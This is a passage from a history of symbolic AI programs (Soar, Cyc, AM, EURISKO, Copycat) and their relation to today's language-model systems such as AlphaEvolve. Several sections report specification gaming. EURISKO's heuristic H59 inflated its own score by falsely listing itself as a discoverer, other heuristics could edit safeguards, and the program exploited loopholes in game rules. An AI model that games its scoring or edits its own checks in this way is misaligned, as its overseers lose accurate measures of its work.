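Soar suited this work because a mission breaks down naturally into subgoals. To carry out a patrol, the pilot may have to intercept an intruder, and to do that, get into position to fire a missile. If the intruder turns away, the conditions for the lower goals no longer hold, and the program can drop them without abandoning the patrol.

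The exercise is good evidence that thousands of explicit rules could run together in real time, in a world that changed while the program was deciding. It is much weaker evidence about learning, since programmers had put human pilots' knowledge into the rules. The architecture was general in that the same machinery could also solve water-jug puzzles, but the pilot program built on it could only fly.

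Later versions of Soar also moved away from Newell's hypothesis. According to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, Soar 9 has separate memories for facts and past episodes, alongside its rules. Its developers had evidently decided that chunking alone was not enough for long-term learning.

### A common-sense fact from English to an answer

Lenat came to Cyc from EURISKO, which kept running out of new rules of thumb. He thought people don't run out because they can draw on a huge store of everyday knowledge, often by analogy. His team at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, started by encoding encyclopedia articles, but soon turned to what an encyclopedia leaves out because its readers already know it. Lenat (1995) gives several examples, including that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut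 butter, but half a table is not a table.

To enter that fact, a member of the team had to translate it into CycL, Cyc's logical language. The translation starts by treating each meal as a thing in its own right. It might seem simpler to write "eats(Fred, sandwich)", but then there is nowhere to put the time, the place or the company, and every added detail means redefining "eats". If the meal has a name, each detail can be a separate statement about it. With simplified names, and question marks for variables, the fact becomes:

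```
(implies
  (and (isa ?MEAL Eating)
       (performedBy ?MEAL ?PERSON))
  (awakeDuring ?PERSON ?MEAL))
```

In words, a person who performs an act of eating is awake while it lasts. Suppose Cyc also has three statements about last Tuesday: Meal1 is an act of eating, Fred performs Meal1, and Meal1 takes place at noon. Somebody then asks whether Fred was asleep at noon.

1. Meal1 and Fred fit the conditions of the rule, so Fred was awake during Meal1.
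2. Meal1 took place at noon, so Fred was awake at noon.
3. Another assertion in Cyc rules out being awake and asleep at the same time, so Fred was not asleep.

The answer is no, and Cyc can display the three steps with the assertion behind each one. The statements about Tuesday don't mention sleep, so a conventional database that held only them could not have answered the question.

Because of exceptions such as sleepwalkers, some of whom do eat, most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. A more specific assertion about sleepwalkers can override the general one without producing a contradiction. This is less rigid than the strict rule about birds and penguins, but somebody still has to enter the exception.

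One assertion can also replace a great many others. 10,000 kinds of animal form about 50 million pairs, too many for anyone to enter a separate assertion for each, such as that no mouse is a moose. Instead, a person can enter the family tree and one rule, that if neither of two kinds belongs to the other, no animal belongs to both. The same rule would be wrong for professions, because a plumber can be a musician. Lenat's 1995 list has a separate assertion for professions, that if one isn't a specialization of the other, they are likely to be independent. The people entering assertions therefore had to judge how widely each generalization applied.

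### Microtheories and specialist reasoners

In ordinary logic, a contradiction makes a set of statements useless, because any conclusion follows from it. But common sense is full of apparent contradictions. For example, a table is solid to a person putting down a cup but mostly empty space to a physicist, and Socrates is alive in a discussion of 430 BC but dead in a discussion of 1995.

Cyc deals with this by placing each assertion in one microtheory, a set of assertions that hold in one context. A specialized microtheory can inherit from more general ones. The statements about the table can then sit in two contexts, and a reasoner working in one never uses statements from the other. Whitten (1996), in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, counted more than 500 microtheories, and stressed that Cyc's developers had a collection of partial theories of time and space that covered the most common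 cases, and did not claim to have a unified theory of either.

Microtheories let the team write knowledge about one subject without having to make it agree with everything else in Cyc, but the team then had to file each new assertion in a suitable microtheory. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down the hierarchy, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one. These figures come from research quoted in *Cyc* (Yuxi Liu, 2025), a history of the project compiled from archives, talks and old web pages.

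Adding knowledge also slowed Cyc down, as it had Soar. A general-purpose reasoner has to consider every assertion that might be relevant, and with a million assertions it was far too slow. So the team wrote specialist reasoners that each handled one kind of question quickly. When Cyc ran out of time on a problem, they asked a human expert for a shortcut and programmed it in. In Lenat's account, Cyc had two such reasoners in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. By 2007 the team had noticed that Cyc ran faster with its most general reasoner turned off, and in 2010 they turned it off permanently.

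This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that Cyc lacked only knowledge. Lenat could reply that the shortcuts were also a kind of knowledge, and that none of them required a scientific breakthrough. But people had to write the machinery as well as the facts, and they had to write more machinery as the facts accumulated.

### The knowledge pump

Lenat did not expect people to keep entering knowledge into Cyc by hand forever. He compared Cyc to a water pump, which needs some water poured in before it can draw up more.

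1. A reader learns from a text only by already knowing most of what it takes for granted. In "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen", nothing in the grammar shows that "pen" has two meanings. The reader has to know how big sheep are.
2. A program that starts with almost no knowledge can therefore learn almost nothing by reading, however clever its learning method.
3. So people must enter the first portion of knowledge by hand.
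4. The more the program contains, the better it can interpret the next sentence, and the less help it needs. Past some threshold, it can read on its own.
5. After it has read what people have written, it can extend human knowledge by doing experiments.

The first step is persuasive as a description of how people read. The second makes a much stronger claim, because it rules out learning common sense from the texts themselves, for example from how "sheep" and "ink" occur with other words. Lenat thought anyone who hoped to do this with a neural network was looking for a "free lunch".

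He was also willing to put dates on the threshold. Liu collected the forecasts and the sizes that the project reported.

| Date | Reported size of Cyc | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just starting | About 150 person-years to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles, by 1993 |
| 1989–90 | 1 million assertions, which the team put at 0.1% of common sense | The pump works by 1995; around 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc |
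| 1991 | Not stated | Reading overtakes hand entry at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million assertions, after a rewrite | Cyc starts to learn by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 10 million in 2002 and 100 million by 2007; by 2011, everything that humanity collectively knows |
| 2015 | 15 million assertions | The pump is 95% ready |

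The estimated threshold changed. The 1989–90 estimate was that Cyc would need between 10% and 50% of common sense. If a million assertions were 0.1%, this meant at least 100 million assertions, ten times the figure Lenat gave in 1991.

Reports of Cyc's size are hard to compare. Whitten put it at about 400,000 significant assertions in September 1995, fewer than 30,000 of them rules, while Lenat claimed a million in his progress report that year. Whitten also explained that the total sometimes fell when the team replaced many narrow assertions with a single general one. Because such a change could improve Cyc, the total was a poor measure of progress towards any threshold.

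The cost of adding an assertion is a better test of the pump. If each new fact made the next one easier to absorb, the cost should have fallen steeply. By Liu's estimate, it stayed at around $5 from 1990 to 2010 and dropped to about $0.70 after 2015, but by then the team was probably adding mostly business rules for paying customers, which are easier to formalize than common sense. Liu also points out that most industries get cheaper with practice. Cyc took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to reach 30 million assertions. Yuret (1996), in *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, had called it a "two person-century effort" after its first decade.

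Cyc passed 10 million assertions without beginning to read by itself. According to Whitten, its translator from English was not reliable enough in 1995 for Cyc to learn from news articles. In 2006 Cycorp, the company Lenat had formed to continue the project, reported on a system that found new facts in text and checked them against Cyc. Human reviewers judged about half of its sentences correct. That is far too inaccurate for a system that builds long chains of reasoning. If each statement has an even chance of being right, a conclusion that depends on five of them has a 1 in 32 chance of resting on no errors. In 2023 people still had to check every assertion.

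### What outsiders asked Cyc

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project with a list of questions. Hal Finney (2001) summarized Pratt's report on the visit in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*. Pratt hardly got to his list because the questions were obviously far too hard for Cyc, and its results on simpler ones were very uneven.

| Cyc had this | But not this |
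|---|---|
| Bread is a food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation have something to do with each other |
| Which planets are larger than which | The actual size of any planet |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

One short session is a small sample, and any collection of facts has gaps. The hunger example is more damaging than a missing fact would be, because Cyc had both pieces of knowledge but nothing connected them. Finney had the impression that most facts went unused until someone entered a rule that used them. Lenat's pump depended on facts helping to interpret other facts, so it needed those connections more than any particular fact. Cyc also had no sensors, so somebody had to type in the colour of the sky. Yudkowsky later made this lack of perception a main objection to symbolic AI.

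Four years later, in July 1998, the Pentagon tested Cyc and a dozen other AI systems, according to *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001), a *Los Angeles Times* article that Finney was discussing. Each team received 300 pages of abstruse material to program into its system, which then had to answer a series of complicated strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored better than all the others put together, and the Pentagon made it the core of a new programme on large knowledge bases. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded Cyc through two such programmes between 1997 and 2004.

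Finney saw no conflict between this success and Pratt's visit. Cyc was good at combining facts once it had them, and its team had years of practice at entering them. The Pentagon's 1998 test supplied the necessary facts with the questions, so it measured how well Cyc worked as an expert system. Pratt had tested its common sense by asking about things that nobody had supplied for the occasion.

Another member of the mailing list defended the project, saying that Cyc was probably much further along than any other attempt at common sense, and that if Pratt wanted objective measures, he should create some. Finney answered that Cyc's lead didn't matter if it was not yet far enough along to be useful. He also thought it a bad sign that Lenat had apparently not invited Pratt back to see the improvement. Pratt did not change his mind, and told Stanford Magazine that Cyc's knowledge and reasoning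 had fallen short of the claims made for them.

### Lenat's defence and the critics' case

Lenat's best evidence came from the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc from 2007 to help researchers find patients for studies. A doctor could type a query such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, MIT Technology Review, 2016), and Cyc was supposed to return the patients with the reasoning that had selected them. In 2019 Lenat said that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries were already in its knowledge base. If so, general knowledge entered years earlier, for no particular purpose, had spared the clinic some of the work of building an expert system for heart surgery from scratch.

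The figure is Lenat's own, and it shows that Cyc used the old assertions, but not that it needed them. Some former employees, writing anonymously on a web forum, suspected that a specialized database could have done most of what Cyc did for its customers. They also said that programmers often wrote algorithms by hand to produce answers that Lenat believed Cyc was deriving from general principles. Liu, who quotes them at length, calls these claims unverified rumours. The doctors' English was also less free than it looked, because they typed short phrases and then selected what they meant from Cyc's suggestions.

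Critics mainly complained that nobody outside Cycorp could tell how well Cyc worked. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, wrote in 2015 that Cycorp had published no systematic evaluation and very few examples of common-sense reasoning. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) judged that the field regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that even specialists in knowledge representation more or less shared this opinion. He invited Cycorp to choose any task and show Cyc doing it outstandingly well.

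Lenat often cited sentences with ambiguous pronouns as a test that only real common sense could pass. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Liu found no published score for Cyc on this kind of test, and neural language models have since learned to pass such tests.

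Lenat blamed academic taste for much of the hostility to Cyc. He thought researchers wanted an elegant theory, the equivalent of Maxwell's equations for thinking, and would try anything to avoid decades of tedious data entry. He was partly right, and Cyc's developers did confront problems, such as reasoning across contexts, that smaller projects could ignore. But academic taste doesn't explain why Cyc failed to learn by reading when it had the knowledge that was supposed to make reading possible. In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that what remained to be added mostly concerned particular fields such as finance or oncology. That would be a reasonable description of a finished commercial product, but the original plan had been for Cyc to learn such things for itself.

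### Both projects and language models

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), published the year Lenat died, proposed combining Cyc with large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. Cyc can show each step of an argument and the source of each premise, but it has trouble with English. In a combined system, the language model could translate English into CycL, and Cyc could check what followed from it. Marcus had complained in 2015 about the lack of evidence for Cyc.

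Liu argues that the proposal undermines the reasoning behind Cyc. Lenat had always said that nobody could translate English into logic without common sense, and that no program could acquire common sense without a large stock of hand-entered knowledge. Yet the paper acknowledged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which had learned from text without such a stock, were often better than Cyc at understanding language. At least one of Lenat's claims must therefore be wrong. A defender could reply that a translator which is usually right would still benefit from a system that checks its reasoning. This may be true, but Lenat had meant Cyc to be the foundation rather than a check on another system.

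Cycorp has stayed in business. In 2021 its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* still contrasted Cyc, with its tens of millions of rules, with machine learning that could not explain its results. The company withdrew OpenCyc, a free subset, in 2017, and a version for researchers disappeared around 2019, which has made it difficult for anyone else to build on the work. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) addresses Lenat and Marcus's requirements for trustworthy AI, but describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and criticizes the system as proprietary and complex. As of 2025, Liu saw no sign that Cyc would ever achieve general intelligence.

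Soar is free to download, and researchers are still extending it. They too now use language models to supply the knowledge that chunking cannot produce. *NL2GenSym* uses them to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products, queries a language model whenever Soar reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the answer into a permanent rule, so Soar does not need to query the model again in similar cases.

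This fills the gap in Newell's design well, since an impasse marks where knowledge is missing. It also makes chunking riskier. In the water-jug puzzle, Soar derived its new rule from rules it already had, so the new rule was as reliable as they were. A rule derived from a language model's advice is only as reliable as that advice, and Soar will apply it every time the conditions match. But the rule is legible, so a person who notices the mistake can find the rule and remove it.

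## EURISKO and Copycat: hand-written programs with flexible behaviour

People could read the rules in Soar and Cyc, but had also written most of the behaviour those rules produced. EURISKO and Copycat were also readable, hand-written programs, but they regularly surprised the people who wrote them. EURISKO, which Lenat developed from 1976 until he started Cyc, rewrote its own rules of thumb and designed war-game fleets that beat experienced players who had jeered at them. Copycat, by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, solved analogy puzzles about strings of letters and could give a different answer each time it ran. Yudkowsky and other designers of the late 1990s took both programs as models because they seemed to show that readable code did not have to behave rigidly, though the strength of that evidence depends on where the flexibility came from.

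### From lists to numbers

EURISKO grew out of AM, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford and finished in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for investigating them. The concepts did not include numbers. A concept's definition was a short program in Lisp, a language in which programs have the same form as the data they work on, so one program can edit another as easily as it edits a list of names.

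AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. Each task came with reasons that had numerical values, and AM chose the task with the highest total. One heuristic was to look for a less strict version of any test that things hardly ever passed.

Equality of lists is such a test, since two lists picked at random are almost never the same. Its definition was roughly this:

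```
equal(x, y) is true if
  x and y are both empty, OR
  neither is empty
    AND their first items match
    AND equal(rest of x, rest of y)
```

Without the line about first items, the same procedure tests whether two lists have the same length. AM produced this looser test, and a heuristic called CANONIZE then searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would become equal. Replacing every item with the symbol T does this, so "cat, dog, fish" and every other list of three things become "T, T, T".

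These lists of Ts behave like whole numbers, but Haase points out in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that it was Lenat who named them "Numbers". AM then defined addition and multiplication. When it found that some numbers could be factorized only in pairs, such as 7 = 1 × 7, it grouped them into a new concept, the primes. Restricting addition to primes led it to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

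CANONIZE never worked again after that, because it recognized only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting items, and a list of identical Ts left no further changes to recognize. AM's definitions also grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits stopped producing much of interest. Lenat concluded that AM needed new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, and he decided to let a program discover those too.

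### Heuristics in small pieces

Lenat first tried applying AM's heuristics to one another, and the results were terrible. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 report on the project, he traced the trouble to the way he had stored the heuristics. Each had an IF part and a THEN part, and either could be a page of Lisp. A small change to a page of code usually breaks it, whereas changing a two-line definition of a set slightly often gives another sensible definition.

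So over six years he and his colleagues broke the heuristics into parts. Many rules printed a message at the end, for example, so they created a separate slot for final messages and moved the printing commands there. They did the same for other kinds of test and action, which produced dozens of slots and cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another held a slower, more reliable test, and others held the conjectures to make or the concepts to define. Because a slot's contents had a known purpose and format, an edit to them was much more likely to make sense.

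EURISKO could also create slots. When it worked on three-dimensional computer chips, some devices had hundreds of entries under "Parts". One heuristic for overfull slots proposed dividing the list, and another split it by type into gates, wires and so on. On average, EURISKO added one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

EURISKO also had several agendas, one for each broad topic, so that it would stay with a subject after the easy discoveries ran out. It chose a topic for minutes or sometimes days, then a task from that topic's agenda, then a heuristic to run for perhaps a minute. Before starting the top task, it checked whether the reasons for the task still held. Suppose three tasks have ratings of 700, 650 and 600, and the check lowers the first to 620. The second task moves to the top, and if its check leaves it at 640, EURISKO starts it. EURISKO doesn't need to check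 the third, because ratings almost never go up at this stage.

### Rules that rewrite rules

A heuristic had the same form as any other concept, so heuristics could work on heuristics. Lenat describes what happened to one called H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalizing any operation with a good record, so EURISKO put "find generalizations of H12" on an agenda.
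2. When this task reached the top, a further heuristic found that H12's quick relevance test joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR instead.
3. H12′ passed its quick test much more often, but it passed the slower, reliable test no more often than H12 had. EURISKO deleted it.
4. EURISKO then wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Others prohibited any generalization of the quick test, or any change to the main connective in a slot.
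5. Most of these were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first, along with a variant of the second.

The rule about flightless birds shows why the prohibition is sensible. "X is a bird AND X is not a penguin" is true of robins but not of trout, and replacing AND with OR makes it true of everything.

Each heuristic also had a numerical worth of up to 1,000, based on how useful it had been. One of the first that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited, but could not see from reading it why it was so good. He monitored the program and found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 raised its own worth by adding its name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing.

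H59 is a useful case for the argument about legibility. It was an explicit rule in a language Lenat had designed himself, but he still had to watch it run before he understood it. He could then identify exactly what was wrong. Preventing the same trick in other forms was harder, because heuristics could edit any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small core of code that the rest of EURISKO could not change.

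Another heuristic called for deleting every machine-written heuristic. EURISKO happened to delete that one early on, which ended the problem. Lenat had also made the main control loop editable, hoping that EURISKO would improve it, but its changes there always caused bugs, which he blamed on its limited knowledge of programming and learning. Self-modification therefore worked best on small pieces of knowledge and failed on the control loop that used them.

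### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's most famous success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a competition for players of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has about 50 adjustable features, such as armour and engines. With ten settings for each, a single ship has 10^50 possible designs. Most battles require little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually wins.

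Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and gave EURISKO a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for rules to explain why the winner had won. If several rules fitted, it designed further fleets to distinguish between those rules. The changes were random at first, but the new rules soon guided them. The work took 1,300 hours of computing, and each simulated battle took 2 to 30 minutes.

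EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Nearly all the other entrants brought about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left 15 enemy ships against 81, the second left 11 against 70, and after five exchanges the enemy had none. The fleet won the tournament, although Lenat and his colleagues had never played the game. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of fast ships without armour.

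Part of the design came from an accident in a simulated battle, when a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side and the enemy could not hit it. EURISKO made a rule of including such a ship, then searched for something that could destroy one, in case an opponent included one too. Lenat's opponent in the 1981 final surrendered without fighting after Lenat explained that, if EURISKO were losing, the unhittable ship could stay in the battle while all the others withdrew for repairs, as many times as necessary.

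EURISKO was good at finding loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that such discoveries had little to do with real naval warfare. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because human players designed fleets on principles that hold in real life.

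Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. These percentages are only his impression, and nobody ran the program without him to see how far it would get. EURISKO ran overnight, and every morning Lenat went through the results, deleting heuristics he considered wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. Some of the mistakes he removed would have wasted huge amounts of time.

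Most of EURISKO's opponents in 1981 had converged on roughly the same fleet, which the game's designers had calculated to be the best, so one good counter to it was enough to win. The runner-up had a fleet like EURISKO's, though less extreme, so a person could also find the weakness in the standard design. EURISKO's second victory is better evidence, because most of its general heuristics still held after rule changes made many of its best designs illegal or useless. One such heuristic was to choose a value that was nearly, but not quite, the most extreme possible.

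EURISKO's results elsewhere varied. In mathematics, it ran for 500 hours and produced about 200 concepts that Lenat considered interesting, but no powerful new heuristics. In chip design, it found a simple device that performed two logical operations at once. In Lisp programming, it found that a fast test of equality could sometimes replace a slower one, and tried the substitution throughout its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the replacements were bugs.

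### Why AM and EURISKO worked, and why they stalled

Lenat and John Seely Brown gave the best-known explanation of AM's success in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). They attributed it to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. Useful mathematical ideas are short expressions in Lisp, so a program that makes small changes to short expressions will often find them. AM lost this advantage as the expressions grew longer. Lenat had to recreate it for heuristics by designing suitable slots, and EURISKO had to keep adding slots to preserve it.

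If this is right, the programs owed much of their success to the language in which they worked. AM discovered numbers by deleting one line from the definition of list equality, which worked because someone had written the definition in that particular way. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked rather like a fluke.

In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) complained that this was the second of three explanations. In his thesis, Lenat had credited AM's success to its heuristics and blamed its limits on its inability to write new ones. By 1987, when he was working on Cyc, he and Feigenbaum thought the real limit was a lack of everyday knowledge. Nobody had tested any of the three explanations by experiment. Dietterich suspected that AM's basic operations for building new concepts produced so many interesting ones that almost any search method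 would have found them. As evidence, he cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, that applied a set of such operations by brute force and found addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more without editing any definitions.

This damages the idea that AM needed its heuristics to reach arithmetic more than the idea that they helped it decide what to study next. Haase (1986) makes this distinction in an earlier paper also called *Discovery Systems*. Haase had spent a year at MIT rebuilding EURISKO as a program called Cyrano. He found that multiplication was one editing step from AM's starting point and the idea of a divisor was five, so an exhaustive search would have reached both. He thought AM's real achievement was to define concepts such as "prime" that became starting points for further discoveries. He considered Lenat and Brown's explanation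 correct but incomplete, because the program also had to produce concepts it could build on, which CANONIZE had failed to do.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, objected that nobody could properly assess such explanations, because Lenat had left AM's techniques obscure. In the article, which Partridge reprinted in 1990, they warned that researchers sometimes use an impressive program to support a theory that doesn't match how the program works. Lenat's descriptions of the heuristics were often vague on crucial points, such as what counted as "rarely". He conceded that he had not described the rules in enough detail, but insisted that his account of the control structure was accurate. He added that he had coded some of the 243 published heuristics together, so the program had about 150, some of them very large.

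The source code might have settled this, but Lenat never published it and later said he had not kept a copy. It turned up in November 2023, shortly after his death. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes searching for file names that Lenat had given in his thesis with a joking invitation to steal the program. The search led to an archive of Stanford's old computer files, where a password had protected Lenat's folder while he was alive. White-flame's collection *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* contains the earlier program, AM, which had to run on a machine with about 256,000 words of memory. Lisp itself took up more than half of that. A user called seveno4 then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes", and seveno4's *EURISKO* has instructions for running it on a modern computer.

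The discovery shows that EURISKO was a real and largely complete program, which some people had come to doubt. It doesn't show how much the program could do without Lenat. He had worked for years at Xerox in a single saved session, full of things that he and EURISKO had added, and a former colleague thinks that no copy of that session survives. But researchers can now remove heuristics or restore the old page-long format, as Dietterich asked, and see what EURISKO still finds.

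### "Abc goes to abd; what does ijk go to?"

Copycat is flexible in how it interprets each puzzle, but it does not rewrite its code or keep what it learns from one puzzle to the next. Hofstadter and Mitchell developed it in the 1980s, and Mitchell described it in detail in *Analogy-Making as Perception* (1993). Its puzzles are analogies between letter strings, which they chose because even such a small domain allows several reasonable answers. If abc changes to abd, then ijk could change to ijl, by moving the last letter one step along the alphabet, or to ijd, by replacing the last letter with d.

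Copycat has three main parts. A workspace holds the strings and whatever the program has worked out about them. The slipnet is a network of about 60 concepts, such as "successor", "leftmost", "opposite" and the letters themselves. Each concept has a changing level of activity, and the links between concepts indicate how easily one can stand in for another. The third part is a set of codelets, pieces of code that each do one small job, such as checking whether two neighbouring letters are consecutive. Copycat picks among the waiting codelets at random, with better odds for the more urgent ones.

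A typical run on ijk goes like this:

1. Codelets examine letters more or less at random. One finds that b follows a in the alphabet and links them. This activates "successor" in the slipnet, which adds more codelets that look for successors.
2. Other codelets find the same relation between i and j and between j and k. Copycat groups abc into one run of successors and ijk into another.
3. Further codelets match the two groups and the letters in the same positions, so that c corresponds to k.
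4. A codelet proposes a rule for the change from abc to abd. It could be "replace the rightmost letter with d", but Copycat usually prefers "replace the rightmost letter with its successor", because Hofstadter and Mitchell ranked "successor" as a deeper concept than any particular letter.
5. Copycat applies the rule to ijk and gets ijl.

Throughout the run, a number called the temperature measures how poorly the findings fit together. It runs from 100, when there is no structure at all, down towards 0. Copycat chooses almost at random at high temperatures and increasingly favours the strongest options as the temperature falls, so it explores widely at first and commits only when an interpretation starts to work. In a Python translation of the program, an option of strength *s* at temperature T gets a weight of *s* raised to the power (100 − T)/30 + 0.5. If two rival groupings have strengths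 of 60 and 30, the stronger one wins 59% of the time at a temperature of 100 and 92% of the time at a temperature of 10.

### The trouble with xyz

The puzzle "abc goes to abd; what does xyz go to?" starts the same way, and Copycat usually arrives at the same rule, but z has no successor. Many people answer xya, treating the alphabet as a circle. Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately ruled this out by giving Copycat an alphabet that stops at z.

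When the rule fails, the temperature jumps, and codelets start breaking up the interpretation behind it. The failure also activates the concept of z, which activates the concept of the last letter of the alphabet. Since a is the first letter, a codelet may now match a with z as opposites. If it does, "opposite" becomes active and makes other reversals easier. "Leftmost" can then replace "rightmost", and "predecessor" can replace "successor". The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

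Hofstadter and Mitchell ran each puzzle 1,000 times. These are approximate shares of the runs:

| Puzzle | Answer | Share of runs | How Copycat reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ijk | ijl | 98% | Replaces the last letter with its successor |
| ijk | ijd | 2% | Replaces the last letter with d |
| xyz | xyd | 81% | Replaces the last letter with d |
| xyz | wyz | 11% | Reverses both the position and the direction |
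| xyz | yyz | 7% | Reverses the position but not the direction |

Copycat rates an answer by the final temperature, with lower being better. The average was about 14 for wyz and 22 for xyd. Copycat usually gave a literal answer, but it gave a better rating to the elegant wyz, which it rarely found. Many people also prefer wyz once it is explained to them.

### Whether Copycat's choices emerge

No line of Copycat's code specifies the answer wyz, or that it should appear in one run out of nine. The answer depends on hundreds of small random choices that affect one another, and Hofstadter and Mitchell had to run the program to find out how often it occurred. In that sense the choice does emerge. Mitchell also disabled parts of the program and observed how the answers changed, a kind of experiment that no one did on AM.

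But Copycat's designers had built in everything the answer needed. They put "opposite" into the slipnet, linked "first" to "last" and "successor" to "predecessor", and decided how deep each concept was. They also created the obstacle by leaving out a link from z to a, which would have let Copycat apply its first rule and answer xya. With 60 concepts for a world of 26 letters, the slipnet contained little that was irrelevant, so the right reversal was easy to find. In *Analogy just looks like high-level perception* (1998), Kenneth Forbus and colleagues argued that Copycat was too closely tied to its tiny domain to support general conclusions about analogy.

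Hofstadter replied to this kind of criticism that a small domain makes it possible to study flexible interpretation at all, whereas other analogy programs were given descriptions in which people had already picked out the relevant facts. This is a good defence of Copycat as a model of how concepts shift under pressure from context, but a weaker one of Copycat as a route to general intelligence. A person would have to write a new slipnet for each new subject, and Cyc's history suggests how long that could take. A random search through a slipnet with a million concepts would also have far more irrelevant reversals to try.

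### Language models as a source of changes

EURISKO's basic method, which is to change some code, test it and keep what works, has since become very productive. The main difference is that a language model now proposes the changes. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman et al., 2022) showed why this matters by putting one to five bugs into a small program and comparing random edits with edits by a model that had learned from programmers' changes to code. As the number of bugs increased, the success rate of random edits fell exponentially. If a random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of fixing one bug, the chance of fixing five at once is 1 in 10 billion. The model's success rate fell roughly in a straight line, because it had learned which changes tend to go together.

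AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same idea on a larger scale (Novikov et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then gives Google's Gemini models some of the best versions so far, with their scores, and prompts them for an improvement. It runs and scores the new version, then adds it to its collection. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the previous best method, published in 1969, needed 49. On about 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in roughly three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

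| | EURISKO | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What proposes changes | Heuristics and a few general editing operations | Gemini language models |
| Why many of the changes make sense | Lenat divided the code into slots that suited the edits | The models have learned from a vast amount of human code and text |
| What selects among them | Simulations, experiments and Lenat's morning review | A scoring program that a person writes |
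| Whether the system can alter its own scoring | Yes, until Lenat protected part of the code | No, the scoring program is outside the code it edits |

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see what each contributed. Results got worse when the models had to start from the original program every time, had less background information, or were smaller. So AlphaEvolve's success depends on both the language model and the cycle of testing and selection. In EURISKO, Lenat largely did both jobs himself, by designing the representation that made good changes likely and throwing out many of the bad ones.

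Keeping the scoring program out of a system's reach prevents H59's trick, but not the trick with the crew of 101. EURISKO found designs that did well under the rules of Traveller without changing them, and any system that searches for high scores can do the same with a carelessly written test. AlphaEvolve has done best in areas such as mathematics and computing, where people can write a test that measures almost exactly what they want.

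AlphaEvolve also separates the source of ideas from the finished program, which designers in the 1990s tended to treat as one. The ideas come from neural networks whose weights nobody can read, but the finished program is ordinary code. One such program helps to assign jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, and recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise be wasted. Google's engineers preferred it to a neural network trained for the same job, partly because they could read and correct it.

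## The neural networks of the 1990s and whether they would scale

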